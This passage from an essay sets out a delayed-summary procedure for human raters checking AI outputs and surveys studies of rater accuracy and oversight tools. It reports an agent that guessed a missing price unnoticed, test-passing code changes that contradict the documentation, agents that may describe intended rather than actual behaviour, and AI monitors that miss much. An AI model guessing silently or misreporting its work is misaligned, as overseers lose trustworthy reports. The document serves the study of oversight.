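Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) included a summary step in the final evaluation for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Two labelers read each of 40 popular books, wrote their own summaries, and then rated summaries by several models and by the other labeler. They agreed nearly 80 percent of the time on which model-written summaries were better. But nobody rated the summaries without first writing one, so it is unclear how much the writing helped.

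These labelers summarized the source, whereas the summary step discussed so far would have raters summarize the output. Summarizing the source gives a rater something to compare the output with. For the report on the salty wells, a rater would have to study the well measurements and write their own account of them before opening the report. That would check the report's conclusion much better, but the rater would have to redo much of the AI system's work.

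### Recent rating instructions

Several recent projects required raters to give reasons, but not before scoring. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators chose the better of two answers and gave a one- or two-sentence justification alongside the choice. In the related *HelpSteer3* (2025), annotators wrote free-text feedback on how helpful each answer was. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), labelers compared two summaries, then described the most important shortcoming of one.

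*RAVEL* (2026) required annotators to score every response, but to choose an error type from a menu only if the score was below 3. A low score therefore takes more work than a high one, which gives a tired annotator a reason to be lenient.

Written comments can also be very short. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 annotators assessed feedback on stories and wrote feedback of their own. Their comments averaged 56.5 characters, or about ten words, and they typically spent 82 seconds on each example. The average is lower because they could enter "n/a" if they saw no problems, but an employer who adds a text box without further instructions probably won't get much longer comments.

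Peer review has a closer equivalent. The 2026 reviewer instructions for AAAI, a large AI conference, recommend opening a review with a summary of four to ten sentences, partly to show that the reviewer understood the paper. The summary is optional, but reviews with all the recommended elements carry more weight. Because reviewers can write it with the paper open, a good summary may show only that they can paraphrase the abstract.

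### A procedure for a batch of six

An employer could base a rating procedure on the findings about delayed summaries. Before raters start, the employer would tell them what counts as understanding, as in the experiments on test expectancy.

1. The rater reads all six outputs in a row.
2. The software hides the outputs and shows their titles one at a time, in the order in which the rater read them. The rater writes a short summary of each from memory.
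3. Under each summary, the rater notes what they could not reconstruct and rates their understanding from 1 to 7.
4. The rater reopens each output, compares it with the summary and checks the missing parts, using the output's sources where possible.
5. The rater approves the output, rejects it or marks it as not understood, in which case someone else takes over.

The order in step 2 gives every output the same delay, as in the keyword experiment. In reverse order, the last output would have no delay and the first would be delayed by ten tasks.

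Raters should record their understanding before they reopen the text, because it will then look familiar and read easily, and the summary was meant to replace those cues.

In step 3, a rater of the road-salt report might write, "Salt from roads, washed down by snowmelt, reaches wells in spring. Can't say how it gets through the clay." The rater can't tell the reason for this gap without reopening the report. They may find a paragraph on the clay that they had forgotten, or they may find that the report never explains it, which is a reason to doubt the conclusion.

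This is how the steps compare with the experiments:

| Step | Closest experimental condition | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Read six outputs in a row | Students read six encyclopedia texts before writing keywords | The texts had at most 1,600 words and covered unrelated subjects |
| Summarize from memory | Students summarized five texts after reading them all | Nobody had planted errors in the texts |
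| Note gaps, rate understanding | Students rated each text from 1 to 7 | Students did not list gaps |
| Reopen and check | Students chose which texts to reread | Students reread to learn more, without consulting sources |
| Approve or reject | None | Students took a test on the text |

Step 3 depends on raters noticing their own gaps, and they will sometimes miss them. A rater who has forgotten that a report discussed the clay at all may write a smooth summary and leave the notes blank. Step 4 therefore includes comparing the whole summary with the output as well as looking up the listed gaps.

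### Open text, single reports and pass marks

Raters can look up a forgotten figure, but the students had to answer from memory. So in step 3, raters should list missing connections and ignore most missing figures, such as the number of wells the town sampled. Otherwise they will spend step 4 looking up details, and their ratings will reflect how much they memorized.

A rater with only one long report could treat its sections as a batch. But sections on one subject are hard to tell apart, and judging them separately can hide errors that depend on context from elsewhere in the report. The book project ran into this second problem. To save time in training, Wu and colleagues had labelers judge most summaries against a short passage or a set of lower-level summaries, not the whole book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear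 that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and described a marriage proposal. A labeler with the same passage could easily have accepted that summary.

Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any earlier stage, because errors accumulated. A rater who has approved every section of a report still has to judge whether the sections support its conclusion. Self-explanation, which needs no delay, may suit a single report better than a delayed summary.

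The third mismatch concerns the pass mark. Delayed summaries improve ranking but probably don't reduce overconfidence, so a rater could put six outputs in the right order and still set the pass mark too low.

An employer could fix the number of outputs to recheck instead of setting a minimum level of understanding. Each rater would thoroughly recheck the two or three outputs they rated lowest for understanding, which is about how many of six texts the students in the keyword experiment returned to. This requires only a ranking of the outputs, but it wastes effort when the rater understood the whole batch well and lets too much through when they understood almost none of it.

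Alternatively, the employer could set a separate minimum score for each rater. Stiennon and colleagues set similar thresholds for confidence. Their labelers indicated how sure they were that one summary was better than another, and the researchers judged some of the same pairs. For each labeler, they found the confidence level above which the labeler's choices should match the researchers' 80 percent of the time. An employer could mix outputs with known faults into the batches and find the score above which each rater's approvals are usually right. This requires many such outputs per rater. It may also discard useful judgments, since the researchers found that low-confidence labels still improved their model's training.

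### What the procedure would cost

Suppose each output has 2,400 words and a rater reads 240 words a minute, so that reading takes 10 minutes. Scoring takes 2 minutes, writing a summary 5, noting gaps and rating understanding 1, and reopening the output to check it 4. If the rater writes five keywords instead of a summary, that takes about 1 minute. These are the totals for six outputs, in minutes:

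| | Ordinary rating | With keywords | With summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Writing from memory | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Noting gaps, rating understanding | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Reopening and checking | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Scoring | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 72 | 108 | 132 |

Summaries would raise the cost of rating by 83 percent and keywords by 50 percent. The increase would be smaller if raters already recheck doubtful passages, and larger if checking a source takes longer than looking up a paragraph.

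The writing time is a guess, but the book project provides some support for it. Labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage of some 450 words and 4 minutes to summarize it. Reading a whole book took them over 12 hours, and writing the summary took a little over an hour. A summary step therefore adds little time relative to reading when outputs are long, which is also when raters are most likely to misunderstand them, but it makes little sense for a two-paragraph answer.

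Batches are harder to manage when the outputs are long. Six thirty-page reports would take nearly four hours to read, so raters might not write their first summary until the afternoon or the next day. The delay was much shorter in most of the experiments, and after a night's sleep raters may have forgotten useful information as well as wording.

### What else an hour could buy

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid raters used web searches to check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. They checked 13 to 25 sentences an hour, depending on the experiment. At that rate, the extra hour could cover two to four of the more than one hundred sentences in each output. Individual raters were right 75 percent of the time in the first experiment, so even these checks would miss errors. A few checks can still be worthwhile if they cover the claims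 the conclusion depends on. Someone who has just summarized the output should know which claims those are, so it may be best to split the hour between summarizing and checking.

A second rater would need 12 minutes per output under the assumptions above, so an hour would be enough for a second opinion on five of the six. Two raters can't outvote each other, but their disagreements show which outputs need another look. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for single labelers. In the first experiment by Jain and colleagues, with five or six raters per sentence, majority votes were right 81 percent of the time. If five raters were each right 75 percent of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 90 percent of the time. The actual gain was much smaller,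 evidently because raters tend to get the same sentences wrong. Similarly, a clear, coherent report with a false conclusion could mislead a second rater as easily as the first.

For software, writing tests may be a better use of time than writing a summary or explanation. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used AI agents to write code. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and one pointed out that reviewing test results is easier than reading the code. One developer said they would stop reading the code if the tests fully captured what the product was supposed to do.

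That condition is hard to meet. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) made 500 software changes that contradicted the documentation but still passed every existing test. In one example, a program that should have counted only exact matches as correct also accepted answers with a similar meaning. A developer who knew what the program was for might notice that its scores no longer meant the same thing.

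AI assistance can also make human checking more accurate, although the kind of assistance matters. Jain and colleagues built an AI system that searched the web and judged whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. It was right 87.7 percent of the time, more often than the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for the human majority. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the system's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

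The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the system's work on the sentences it was unsure about. Only the combination of search results and quoted evidence reliably improved raters' overall accuracy. When the system's verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were right 79 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they did about as well as unaided raters. Raters who also saw the system's reasoning and verdict did even better when the system was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. With the evidence alone, the combination of people and AI reached 91.3 percent accuracy.

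In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool were now right 83 percent of the time on the full set. Seeing the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the system's verdict, reasoning and confidence made raters less accurate on the difficult sentences. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, but raters in the later round also completed only about half as many sentences an hour as those in the first, so they may have been more careful. Either way, an employer would have to keep testing whether the assistance still helps.

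An AI system can also point raters to the decisions that most need checking. Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors that read an agent's work, pick out decisions the user should know about and locate the evidence. Organizing the evidence by behavior improved most of the results. But on real coding sessions, where the right answers came from users' later complaints, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, so a rater who looked only where the monitor pointed would still miss a lot.

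### A display that raised confidence

An employer might prefer to give raters a better overview of the output instead of making them write one. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, in three studies with 12 technology workers each. Participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that carries out web tasks and records its steps.

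In the first study, participants used the existing display. One task was to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price for a child and guessed it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three new displays. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which could explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A rater could make the same mistake by believing the report because they can follow every step from the salted road to the well.

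For the third study, the researchers developed the list into a full display, with links from each requirement to highlighted evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. These were the results:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
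| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer (seconds) | 271 | 230 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts follow from the published averages. Participants found errors faster with the new display but didn't find more of them. The two extra correct judgments were on answers that were right. Participants were also more confident when they missed an error. With so few people, all these differences are uncertain, and the data are compatible with no gain in speed.

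Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green check marks contributed to the false confidence. The display showed a check mark whenever the agent recorded a requirement as met, even if the agent was wrong. Participants could do well-defined checks, such as redoing a calculation, and still miss an error elsewhere. An employer who judged by speed or participants' confidence would have considered the new display a success, so a trial of a summary step should use outputs with known errors and count how many of those errors raters catch.

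### Summaries written by a model

A rater who has to write six summaries could have a chatbot write them all in a minute. The chatbot's summaries would probably look better than ones the rater wrote from memory, but like keywords supplied by someone else, they would give the rater no evidence of their own understanding.

Some people already rely on a model's account of its own work. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues skimmed the agent's closing summary of its changes to check that "it did the right thing based on what it said." Another asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through the new code. Both methods are quick, and a diagram can reveal a missing component. But an agent that has misunderstood its own code may describe what the code was supposed to do rather than what it does.

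Conferences face the same problem with reviewers. The robotics conference CoRL, in its *instruction for reviews*, tells reviewers to read each paper and form an initial assessment before using AI tools. The competition track of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, allows language models as an aid but bans fully automated reviewing. Such rules are hard to enforce because organizers can't see how a reviewer reached an assessment.

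An employer has more control over the software and can hide the outputs during step 2 and block pasting, although a rater with a second device can get around both. Making cheating pointless probably helps more. Writing five keywords takes about a minute, so using a model saves little time. Paying or grading raters by the quality of their summaries would encourage cheating, because polished prose is what models produce most easily. But if nobody ever looks at the summaries, some raters will write nothing useful. A supervisor could instead occasionally pick an output and, without notice, ask the rater to explain one connection in it.

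A model's summary could be useful after the rater has written their own. A model can also write in seconds the kind of keyword list that experts supplied in the German replication. But if it works only from the report, its list will probably repeat the report's mistakes. A close match would then be evidence that the rater had remembered the main points of the road-salt theory, but not that the theory is right about the wells.
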